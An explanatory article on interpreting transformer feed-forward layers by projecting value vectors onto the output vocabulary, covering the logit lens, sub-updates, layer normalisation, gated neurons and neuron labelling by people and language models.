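# Reading and editing feed-forward layers through the output vocabulary: value vectors, concepts and toxicity

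## How feed-forward layers contribute to a language model's predictions

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Most current ones are transformers, which turn the text so far into a prediction through a stack of layers. The stack alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, at a time when most research on transformers dealt with attention.

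Researchers can read feed-forward layers through the output vocabulary to find out what the layers' parameters contribute to a language model's predictions. A feed-forward layer changes the prediction by adding a vector, which is a list of numbers, to the model's internal representation of the text. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the final representation into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the vectors that a feed-forward layer adds. The highest-scoring words often have something recognisable in common, and researchers have edited the vectors behind them to make models produce less toxic text.

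### From a token to a prediction

A course page at Northeastern University uses the unfinished sentence "Miles Davis plays the" as an example. A language model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the work on this subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model then looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and adds information about the token's position. These vectors have 768 numbers each in the smallest GPT-2 and 16,384 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

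From here on every token in the sentence has its own running vector, and its length stays the same from the bottom of the stack to the top. The usual name for it is the residual stream, a way of looking at transformers that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, credit to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each transformer block contains one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, and each of them computes a vector from the residual stream and adds it back in:

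x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

Here x is the residual stream entering the block, x′ is the stream after attention, and x″ is what the next block receives. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 such blocks and Llama 3.1 405B has 126.

The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, "the". The embedding of "the" contains nothing about jazz, so attention has to bring that information in from earlier tokens. Attention computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the current and earlier tokens, with larger weights for the more relevant ones, and it is the only part of the block that moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer then receives only the vector at "the", which can now contain information from "Miles" and "Davis".

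After the last block, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In many models, this is the same vector that served as the token's embedding. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the residual stream. A dot product is calculated by multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and it is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

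These scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and the logits were 2 for "trumpet", 1 for "horn" and 0 for "thing". Softmax would give them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If a layer added something to the residual stream that raised the score of "horn" by 1, "horn" and "trumpet" would each get 47 percent, and "thing" would drop to 6 percent although its score had not changed. Because the probabilities must sum to one, a layer can make a word less likely by raising the scores of others.

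Researchers measure how well a model predicts a text using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20. Anyone who edits a model's weights needs to check its perplexity, because an edit that removes insults may also worsen the model's predictions of ordinary prose.

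The equations above leave out layer normalisation, which most transformers apply before each attention and feed-forward layer, and once more before the unembedding matrix. It shifts and rescales the vector so that its numbers have a standard mean and spread. Researchers who study what layers add commonly omit this step from their formulas. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for changing models through their internal parts, omits it to keep the additive structure clear. Without normalisation, the final residual stream is the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added, and the logits are the sum of the logits that each of these terms would produce alone.

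### What happens inside the layer

The classic feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple function between them. In the notation of Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, and with small constant terms left out, the formula is

FFN(x) = f(W_K x) W_V

where x is the residual stream at one position. The matrix W_K contains a set of key vectors, each as long as x. Multiplying x by W_K means taking the dot product of x with every key, which produces one number per key. The function f then acts on each number separately. In the simplest case f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero; GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that lets slightly negative numbers through. The result is a list of coefficients. The matrix W_V contains one value vector for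 each key, again as long as x, and the layer's output is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient.

A key vector and its value vector together make up a neuron. In a toy example with two-number vectors, the input is (2, 1). One neuron has the key (1, 1) and the value vector (0, 0.5). The dot product of its key with the input is 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the neuron contributes 3 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 1.5). A second neuron has the key (−1, 0). Its dot product is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so its value vector has no effect on this input. The layer therefore outputs (0, 1.5), which is added to the input to give a residual stream of (2, 2.5).

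In the smallest GPT-2, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, four times the dimension of the residual stream, for a total of 36,864 neurons over the 12 layers. The feed-forward layers' two-thirds share of the parameters follows from these sizes. W_K and W_V each contain about 2.4 million numbers, while the four 768-by-768 matrices of the attention layer in the same block contain about 2.4 million altogether.

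Value vectors are fixed after training, so the input changes only the coefficients, which set how much of its value vector each neuron adds. It therefore makes sense to ask what a value vector stands for without running the model on any text.

Many newer models use a gated version of the layer, such as SwiGLU, which Zhang and colleagues describe as having an additional gating matrix. Each neuron in such a layer has two key vectors, and multiplying their results gives the neuron's coefficient. The rest of the computation is the same, with one fixed value vector per neuron.

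### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The words "key" and "value" come from an older kind of network, the neural memory, which compares an input with a set of stored keys and returns a mixture of the values of the best matches. Geva and colleagues observed in 2020 that the formula for a feed-forward layer is almost the same, except that a neural memory applies softmax to its matches so that the weights sum to one, whereas a feed-forward layer leaves its coefficients unnormalised. Others had already noticed the resemblance, but Geva and colleagues also conjectured that each key responds to a particular pattern in the text and that its value represents the words likely to follow that pattern. In their illustration, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the matching value puts most of its weight on "while".

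To test the first half of the conjecture, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and picked ten keys at random from each layer. For each of the 160 keys, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key, and between 65 and 80 percent of the prefixes fitted some pattern.

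In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. One key in the first layer, for example, responded to texts ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 up, the texts that activated a key more often shared a topic. One key in the last layer responded to passages about television series that had no wording in common. A second test, which used no human judges, gave results consistent with this. Deleting the last token of a text changed the coefficients more than deleting the first, and deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

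That is decent evidence that keys respond to patterns, but only one person annotated each key, so we don't know how much two annotators would have agreed. Also, the 25 texts that activate a neuron most strongly, out of a corpus of over 100 million tokens, may not be representative of the many that activate it only moderately.

The evidence for the second half of the conjecture was weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the unembedding matrix, took the top-scoring token, and checked whether it was the actual next word in the text that most activated the matching key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose to 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent for random guessing over a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens. One value vector in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92 percent of the 50 texts that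 most activated its key, as in "due in large part". The test is strict, because a value vector that gives high scores to several sensible continuations fails unless the top one is the next word in one specific sentence. Still, over 96 percent of neurons failed it even in the best layers, so the pairing of "a" with "while" seems to be an exception.

A layer's output also usually depends on many neurons. On a typical input, between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer were active. In at least 68 percent of 4,000 sampled texts, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any single neuron. The exceptions tended to be easy cases that involved common words such as "the" or "of", or texts shorter than five tokens.

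Researchers still use the key-value reading on models later than the one it was developed on. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula and compares a model's own neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to break a model's internal vectors into more understandable parts. The neurons were only slightly less interpretable than the sparse autoencoders.

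### The logit lens

It is odd to multiply a value vector by the unembedding matrix, since the model applies that matrix only to the final residual stream. The precedent is the logit lens, which Jurafsky and Martin credit to the writer nostalgebraist, who introduced it in 2020. This method treats the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and applying softmax. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. According to the page from Northeastern University, the top token for "Miles Davis plays the" changes from "thing" to "jazz", then to "horn", and finally to "trumpet" from earlier to later layers.

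The reason to trust the lens is that layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it. A vector that a middle layer writes is still there at the end unless a later layer cancels it, and the unembedding matrix then uses it to score tokens. But training never requires intermediate vectors to make sense as words, so a model could keep information in another form in the middle layers and convert it later. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A recent refinement from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, multiplies the intermediate vector by a matrix before applying the unembedding matrix. The added matrix estimates how a change at that layer affects the last layer, averaged over a thousand prompts.

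Geva and colleagues used the same procedure on their 16-layer model to see how feed-forward layers change a prediction. For roughly a third of texts, the top token in the bottom few layers was already the model's final answer, and this share grew quickly from layer 10 onwards. In the large majority of cases, adding a feed-forward layer's output left the top token unchanged, even though that output, read alone, usually had a different top token. When the top token did change, the new one was usually a third token that ranked first in neither the feed-forward output nor the vector it was added to. In a sample of 100 such changes in the last layer, 34 were to a related word, such as "later" becoming "earlier", and 66 were to a word distant in meaning, such as "people" becoming "same".

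A feed-forward layer mostly adjusts an existing prediction, using hundreds of neurons at once, so it is not obvious that its additions can be read as words. The low rate of agreement between keys and values might mean that most value vectors have no reading in the vocabulary. Alternatively, they might promote families of related words, which a check of one top token against one sentence would miss. Even if a vector's top words are related, they might reflect a concept the model uses or only a pattern that a person could find in any list of thirty words. The practical question is whether editing such a vector changes the model's output. If a neuron's value vector promotes insults, reducing its contribution should make the output less insulting, unless the insults also come from elsewhere.

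## Splitting an update into value vectors and scoring them against the vocabulary

Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Comparing the top-scoring token with the next word in one sentence uses only one of these scores. In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues worked out how the scores change a prediction.

### Sub-updates and static scores

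Writing out the formula FFN(x) = f(W_K x) W_V neuron by neuron turns it into a sum:

FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value vectors of neuron i, mᵢ is its coefficient, and n is the number of neurons in the layer. Each term mᵢvᵢ is a sub-update. So far this only rearranges the formula, without approximation.

The effect on the prediction follows from the softmax function. Suppose the model stopped right after one sub-update and applied the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens. Let e_w be the unembedding matrix's vector for token w. Before the sub-update, the logit of w is e_w · x, and softmax computes exp(e_w · x) before dividing by the total. This number is the token's unnormalised probability. After the sub-update, it is

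exp(e_w · (x + mᵢvᵢ)) = exp(e_w · x) × exp(e_w · mᵢvᵢ)

because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. The sub-update therefore multiplies the unnormalised probability of w by exp(e_w · mᵢvᵢ). If e_w · mᵢvᵢ is 1, the factor is about 2.7; if it is −1, the factor is about 0.37; and if it is 0, nothing changes. When several neurons act at once, their factors multiply, so a token that one neuron raises by 1 and another lowers by 1 ends up where it started.

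The exponent is a product, mᵢ × (e_w · vᵢ). Geva and colleagues call e_w · vᵢ the static score of the token, because it depends only on the model's weights. The vocabulary projection of a value vector is the list of its static scores for all tokens. The coefficient mᵢ depends on the input but is the same for every token, so a positive coefficient widens or narrows the gaps between tokens without changing their order. Researchers can therefore sort the vocabulary once for each value vector and read the top of the list without running the model. One of GPT-2's value vectors, for example, has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens, and annotators found some shared concept in many other lists.

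Value vectors differ in length, so Geva and colleagues measure the size of a sub-update by multiplying the absolute value of its coefficient by the length of its value vector. They ran two models with 4,096 neurons per layer on 2,000 Wikipedia examples and added up the sizes of all the sub-updates in each layer. The ten largest typically accounted for around 5 percent of the total, and in some layers for over 10 percent. This share is large for 0.24 percent of the neurons, but most of the total is still spread over thousands of small sub-updates.

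### Why a positive score can lower a probability

Geva and colleagues write that a sub-update increases a token's probability when e_w · mᵢvᵢ is above zero and decreases it when it is below zero. This is a common simplification, and it is true only of the unnormalised probability. Softmax then divides by the total over all tokens, which the sub-update has also changed. If p(w) is the probability before the sub-update and s_w stands for e_w · mᵢvᵢ, the new probability is

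p′(w) = p(w) exp(s_w) / Σᵤ p(u) exp(s_u)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The denominator is the average of all the tokens' factors, weighted by how probable each token was. A token becomes more likely only if its own factor is larger than this average.

A toy model with four tokens and two-number vectors shows the difference. The residual stream is x = (0.5, 0.5), and the neuron has the key (1, 1), the value vector (1, 0) and a ReLU activation. The dot product of key and input is 1, so the coefficient is 1. The table gives the probabilities before and after the sub-update, and what they would be if the coefficient were 2 or −1.

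| Token | Embedding | Static score | Before | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | (2, 0) | 2 | 31% | 54% | 71% | 9% |
| tea | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 31% | 33% | 26% | 14% |
| law | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 31% | 12% | 4% | 39% |
| run | (−1, 0) | −1 | 7% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 39% |

"Law" has a score of +0.5, yet with a coefficient of 1 its probability falls from 31 to 12 percent, because its factor of exp(0.5), or 1.65, is below the weighted average of the four factors, 4.22. A token gains probability from this sub-update only if its score is above 1.44, the natural logarithm of 4.22, so "tea", at 1.5, gains only slightly.

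With a coefficient of 2, the score of "tea" doubles to 3, but its probability also falls because "cake" now has a score of 4 and gains probability while everything else loses it. So the same neuron can make "tea" more likely when it fires moderately and less likely when it fires strongly.

The threshold also depends on what the model was already predicting. If "cake" initially had a probability of 99 percent, the average factor would be close to that of "cake" itself, and a coefficient of 1 would cut the probability of "tea" by almost 40 percent. Adding the same number to every token's score would change no probabilities. We can therefore infer little from the sign of a single score, and have to compare the score with those of the tokens that compete for the same position.

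Reading the top of the list is still sound. With a positive coefficient, the highest-scoring token always gains probability, unless all the tokens with any probability are tied. But "this neuron promotes w" is a safe claim only for tokens near the top, since a token in the middle may become more likely in one sentence and less likely in another. The formula also covers only the sub-update's direct effect on the final scores. Later layers read the changed residual stream and may add to the effect or cancel it.

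### What layer normalisation changes

The derivation leaves out the layer normalisation that GPT-2 applies before the unembedding matrix. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the formula as

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of the numbers in x and σ is their standard deviation (with a tiny constant added under the square root). The vectors γ and β are fixed after training, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction of the mean.

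Subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β can all be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, here the unembedding matrix, and static scores can then be computed as before. Dividing by σ can't be folded in, because σ depends on the whole residual stream and so on the input.

Many researchers skip the folding too and multiply the raw value vector by the unembedding matrix. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, justify this by saying that normalisation changes an update's magnitude but not its direction. That is true of the division by σ, which scales every number in the update equally. But γ scales some dimensions more than others, which can change the ranking of the tokens.

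Geva and colleagues checked how much the order changes in practice. For every value vector in GPT-2, they compared the top 30 tokens of the raw vector with the top 30 after applying layer normalisation to it. They measured the overlap as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. The average was 64.5 percent, which corresponds to 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. When they compared the value vectors with random vectors of similar mean and spread, the overlap was about 0 percent. That baseline is easy to beat, because two unrelated lists of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 would hardly ever share one. A person would probably give most of the lists the same label with or without layer normalisation, but about a fifth of the tokens in a typical list depend on that choice.

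The check covers only which tokens rank highest, not how much the sub-update changes their scores, where the division by σ matters more. Suppose the toy model applied RMSNorm without γ before the unembedding matrix. The stream (0.5, 0.5) would become (1, 1), giving "law" a logit of 2. After the sub-update, the stream (1.5, 0.5) would become roughly (1.34, 0.45), and the logit of "law" would be 1.34. Its static score is still +0.5, but now even its logit falls. Adding the value vector made the stream longer, so the normalisation scaled down what was already there, including the part that supported "law".

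Baroni and colleagues measured the size of this problem in the smallest GPT-2, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, they computed the true direct effect on the logit of the correct next token by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. They compared this with the usual shortcut, which keeps σ fixed. The shortcut was off by 49 percent of the average size of the true effect (95 percent confidence interval: 30 to 66 percent). They then replaced σ with a constant in one normalisation layer after another, training the model briefly after each step, and the shortcut was exact in the resulting model.

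They did not repeat the measurement for neurons, whose outputs are far smaller. Smaller outputs do not necessarily mean a smaller relative error, because a short vector also changes σ by an amount proportional to its length. Both results suggest that a vocabulary projection ranks tokens reasonably well but gives a poor estimate of how far their logits will move.

### Gated layers and negative coefficients

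Most current models have gated feed-forward layers, whose neurons have two key vectors each. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 such models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. All of them use SwiGLU except the Gemma models, which use a close relative called GeGLU. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write the coefficient of a gated neuron as

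mᵢ = f(gᵢ · x) × (kᵢ · x)

Here gᵢ is the gate key and kᵢ is the ordinary key. In SwiGLU, f is the Swish function, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z.

The main difference from an ungated layer is that the coefficient can be strongly negative. ReLU coefficients are never negative, and GELU coefficients never fall below about −0.17. In a gated layer, the second factor, kᵢ · x, can be any size, positive or negative. For example, if the gate key's dot product with the input is 2, Swish turns it into 1.76. If kᵢ · x is −2, the coefficient is then about −3.5, so the neuron subtracts 3.5 times its value vector from the residual stream. Swish itself can also be slightly negative, down to about −0.28, in which case the coefficient is small and has the opposite sign to kᵢ · x.

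A negative coefficient reverses the ranking of tokens. In the last column of the toy example, "run", the token with the lowest static score, rises from 7 to 39 percent, while "cake" drops from 31 to 9 percent. "Law" also gains, although its score is now −0.5, because "cake" and "tea" lose more. Someone who read only the top of this neuron's list would label it a food neuron and miss what it does when its coefficient is negative.

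*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a neuron in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B that promotes different words depending on the sign of its coefficient. Neuron 9005 in layer 18 reaches a coefficient of +2.76 on computer code with comparison operators and minus signs. When the coefficient is positive, the neuron promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and the brackets that close a line of code. Its negative response is stronger, with a coefficient of −4.53 on a sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817". It then promotes "wasn't" and "didn't", words for "until" in several languages, and forms of "wait". Avrahamy and colleagues split the value vector into parts to get such clean lists, so the raw projection would be harder to read.

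In gated layers, the value vector alone doesn't show which end of its token list the neuron promotes. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both the ordinary key and the value vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The model could equally well have learned the same neuron with its list reversed. To find out which tokens the neuron promotes, a researcher also has to know the sign of its coefficient.

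Yang and colleagues averaged each neuron's coefficient over text that four models generated from about 1,200 prompts, then counted how many averages were negative. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, between 49.9 and 50.1 percent were. They attribute negative coefficients to activation functions that let small negative values through. For the three gated models, the symmetry seems a better explanation, because if training favors neither sign, half of the neurons should have a negative average.

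The fourth model, GPT-2 Medium, has no gates, and 87 percent of its neurons had a negative average coefficient. GELU keeps negative coefficients small, but they can still matter. Geva and colleagues sometimes found sub-updates with negative coefficients among the ten largest in a GPT-2 layer. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that certain neurons use the negative range of their input to distinguish texts that are very similar but differ in syntax. For toxicity, the sign matters because some value vectors have insults at the bottom of their lists, so a negative coefficient would promote those insults.

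Large positive gate values also matter. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) describes the default gate in modern feed-forward layers as one that keeps growing with its input. Suppressing these large values made trained SwiGLU models worse. But small models of 9 and 30 million parameters, trained from the start with a gate that peaks and then declines, performed within about 0.1 percent of SwiGLU. The range of coefficients thus depends partly on an arbitrary design choice, which is a reason not to reuse one model's threshold for a "strongly active" neuron in another model.

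### Projecting keys and attention weights

A key vector, unlike a value vector, never enters the residual stream. Dar and colleagues nevertheless argued that researchers can read both keys and attention weights in terms of tokens.

Let E be the matrix whose columns are the token embeddings, and let E′ be a matrix that undoes it, so that EE′ is the identity matrix. Inserting EE′ between two vectors changes nothing, so the dot product of the residual stream x with a key k is

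x · k = (xE)(E′k)

The first bracket is the residual stream written as a list of token scores, which is what the logit lens shows. The second bracket is therefore a list of token weights for the key. A neuron fires when the tokens that score highly in the stream also have large weights in its key.

The standard choice for E′ would be the pseudo-inverse, which undoes E exactly. Dar and colleagues found it unsuitable because people can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and the top entries of this projection poorly represent the whole vector. They use the transpose of E instead, which makes the equation above an approximation but is simple to interpret. Each token's weight is the dot product of its embedding with the key, so the top tokens are those whose embeddings would activate the neuron most.

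Multiplying two of an attention head's weight matrices together and projecting the product onto the vocabulary on both sides gives one number for every ordered pair of tokens, about 2.5 billion in GPT-2. For the query and key matrices, a high number means that the head tends to attend from one token to the other. For the value and output matrices, it means that attending to the first token raises the score of the second.

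The table summarises what the projections show. Only the first of them follows directly from the way the model computes its logits.

| Weights | Result of the projection | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector | One score per token | The neuron raises this token when its coefficient is positive |
| Key vector | One score per token | This token's embedding would activate the neuron |
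| Attention, query-key | One score per pair of tokens | The head attends from one token to the other |
| Attention, value-output | One score per pair of tokens | Attending to one token raises the other |

Dar and colleagues tested the idea mostly on GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. They picked a few heads by hand and found token pairs that shared a theme such as gender, geography or spelling. For feed-forward layers, they looked at neurons whose key and value vector shared at least 15 percent of their top 100 tokens. These neurons often dealt with one topic, such as months or organs of the body, but only about 5 percent of neurons met the condition. Because the examples were selected, they show that readable keys exist but not how common they are.

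Other tests did not depend on people's judgement of word lists. In one, Dar and colleagues took two copies of BERT, an older Google language model, trained from different random starting weights, and checked which layers of the two copies had the most similar weights. After projection to the vocabulary, layers tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other copy. Without the projection, the matching looked random. This is good evidence that the projection recovers something the two models share, but the test compared whole layers and doesn't show that any single neuron has a clear meaning.

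Dar and colleagues trained the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the changes in the weights onto the vocabulary. Changes in the feed-forward keys and in several attention matrices often gave words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Changes in the value vectors did not, even though the model adds these vectors to the residual stream. Dar and colleagues call this curious but offer no explanation. Perhaps training did not move the value vectors towards particular words because a classifier no longer has to predict words.

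Reading a neuron's keys and value vector together can reveal a role that neither shows alone. Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions of the ordinary key and the value vector in 12 gated models. In the early and middle layers, the two tended to point the same way, so a neuron strengthened whatever it detected. In the last layers, they tended to point in opposite directions. Suppose a late neuron's ordinary key responds to the prediction "review", and its value vector has "review" at the bottom of its list. When its gate is open, the neuron lowers the score of "review" if the stream leans towards that word. If the stream leans away from it, the coefficient becomes negative and the neuron raises the score. Because the neuron weakens the model's current leaning in either direction, a fixed list of promoted words can't describe it.

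The choice of matrix matters more for keys than for value vectors. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so there is no choice to make. Some models have a separate matrix for each purpose, and their early layers may work with vectors that still resemble the input embeddings. Avrahamy and colleagues considered this when choosing layers to study. In Gemma 2, which shares one matrix, they projected weights from layers 4 and 18. In Llama 3.1, they used layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream is better aligned with the unembedding matrix.

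## Labelling value vectors with concepts

Labelling a value vector with a concept means deciding what its top-scoring tokens have in common. In 2022, Geva and colleagues had graduate students in natural language processing do this for a sample of value vectors. Later researchers used language models instead and tested whether the labels predicted anything about the neurons.

### Annotating by hand

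The sample contained ten randomly chosen value vectors from each layer of two models, with 120 from the smallest GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, the 16-layer Wikipedia model of the 2020 key-value study. For each vector, an annotator read the 30 highest-scoring tokens and looked for patterns shared by at least four of them. The annotator described each pattern and marked it as semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. WikiLM's vocabulary consists of whole words and includes many names, so its annotators could also mark a pattern as "names". They also had a short definition of most words from the WordNet dictionary or Wikipedia. Annotating a vector took 8.5 minutes on average, or about 40 hours for the whole sample.

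The table shows one annotated list, for a value vector in layer 6 of WikiLM.

| Pattern | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Positions and directions (semantic) | front, ahead, forward, preceded, Before, before, rear, fore, Past, prior, anterior, upperparts, lead, backwards, aft, preceding, upstream, posterior, Pre, north, east, Then, northbound, leading |
| Naming (semantic) | Name, surname, name |
| None | hind, Etymology, chin |

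The first pattern is easy to see, but the details depend on the annotator. "Naming" has only three tokens, one short of the required four, although "Etymology" could have been the fourth. The annotator left out "hind", perhaps because the supplied definition describes a fish, but included "leading", which was defined as strips of metal used in printing. "Positions and directions" is a loose description of a list that contains "Past" and "Then", and another annotator might have split it into place and time.

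Geva and colleagues counted how many of the top 30 tokens fitted a pattern. For comparison, the annotators also looked at ten random vectors, and at ten combined outputs from each feed-forward layer.

| Source of the token list | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Whole-layer outputs, stopwords excluded | 11.8% | 19.7% |

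These are shares of tokens, not of vectors. In GPT-2, about 11 of the 30 tokens in an average list fitted a concept. The average vector had 1.1 concepts in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM. The share of matching tokens varied between layers, from 20 to 65 percent in GPT-2 and from 40 to 70 percent in WikiLM, but every layer had readable vectors, including WikiLM's lower layers, where the 2020 comparison of top tokens with next words had found almost no matches. Many of the vectors in those lower layers promote a family of related words instead.

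Most of the patterns in GPT-2's whole-layer outputs were stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") or punctuation, which accounted for 34.2 of the 46 percentage points. Without these, the share drops below that of random vectors. The comparison is slightly unfair, because stopwords take up places in the list that other words could have filled. Still, it is good evidence that splitting an update into value vectors reveals patterns that are hard to see in the sum.

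### Patterns in random vectors

Geva and colleagues drew the entries of the random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real value vectors. Annotators matched tokens to patterns for these untrained vectors at more than two-fifths of the rate for real ones. A substantial part of the 36.7 and 55.1 percent could therefore arise even if the neuron had learned no concept.

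A semantic label on a GPT-2 vector is reasonable evidence that training produced the pattern, but a syntactic label is hardly any evidence of this. Annotators marked 24.9 percent of the tokens from GPT-2's value vectors as semantic, against 4 percent for random vectors. Another 12 percent of the tokens from random vectors were assigned to a pattern, which must be syntactic because the GPT-2 annotation had no category for names. The corresponding share for value vectors is also about 12 percent. In WikiLM's random vectors, the annotators found no semantic or syntactic patterns, only names, which are easy to find in a vocabulary full of them.

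The patterns that annotators saw in the random lists may have been real. Related tokens tend to have similar vectors in the unembedding matrix, so a direction that gives one of them a high score will often give the others high scores too. Part of the coherence of any list therefore comes from how the model arranges its vocabulary, regardless of which vector produced the list.

The baseline of ten random vectors is also small. It yields 300 tokens, so 4 percent is 12 tokens, which can form at most three patterns. Geva and colleagues do not report how often two annotators agreed or whether the annotators knew which lists were random.

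They argue that their figures are more likely too low than too high. The annotators saw tokens without any context, and many tokens were rare words, fragments of words or words with several meanings. Recognizing some patterns also requires knowledge that an annotator may lack, such as "villages in Europe near rivers", or negative polarity items, which are words like "ever" that appear mostly in negative sentences and questions. The argument is plausible, because these difficulties would lead people to overlook real patterns. But people also accept accidental patterns, and the study can't show which error is larger. A better check is to use the label to predict something else about the neuron, then test whether the prediction holds.

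### Language models as annotators

Labelling all 352,256 value vectors of Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, would take about 50,000 hours at 8.5 minutes each. Researchers now mostly use language models for this. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons in 2023. They gave GPT-4 the texts that activated each neuron most, not vocabulary projections, and judged each description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activation on other text. Huang and colleagues then found that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions.

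A neuron's key and its value vector can be about different things. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a component that is active mainly on text about business and competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Someone who saw only the activating texts would label it "business", and someone who saw only the effects would label it "war", but the two together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

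Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on three kinds of evidence, all written by the same model, GPT-4o mini:

- Activating texts: GPT-4o mini reads the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly.
- Vocabulary projection: it reads the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the projection of the value vector, after layer normalisation.
- Token change: researchers run the model on 32 random snippets of text, hold the neuron's coefficient at a high value, and record how each token's logit changes on average. GPT-4o mini then reads the 20 tokens at each end of that list.

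The vocabulary projection needs by far the least compute, since it takes one matrix multiplication and no text. Token change captures effects that pass through later layers, which the projection leaves out.

The researchers tested each label in two ways. In the input test, another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation, so a useless label would pass about half the time. In the output test, they amplified the neuron while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two randomly chosen neurons. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, and guessing would succeed a third of the time.

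The neuron results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 80 neurons from each of its 32 layers. Labels from activating texts passed the input test 85.6 percent of the time, or 89.8 percent when a more elaborate procedure generated several descriptions and kept the best. Labels from token change passed 74 percent of the time, and labels from vocabulary projection passed 71.2 percent of the time. The vocabulary projection result is well above chance even though the method uses no input texts, which fits the earlier observation that some neurons respond to the same words they promote.

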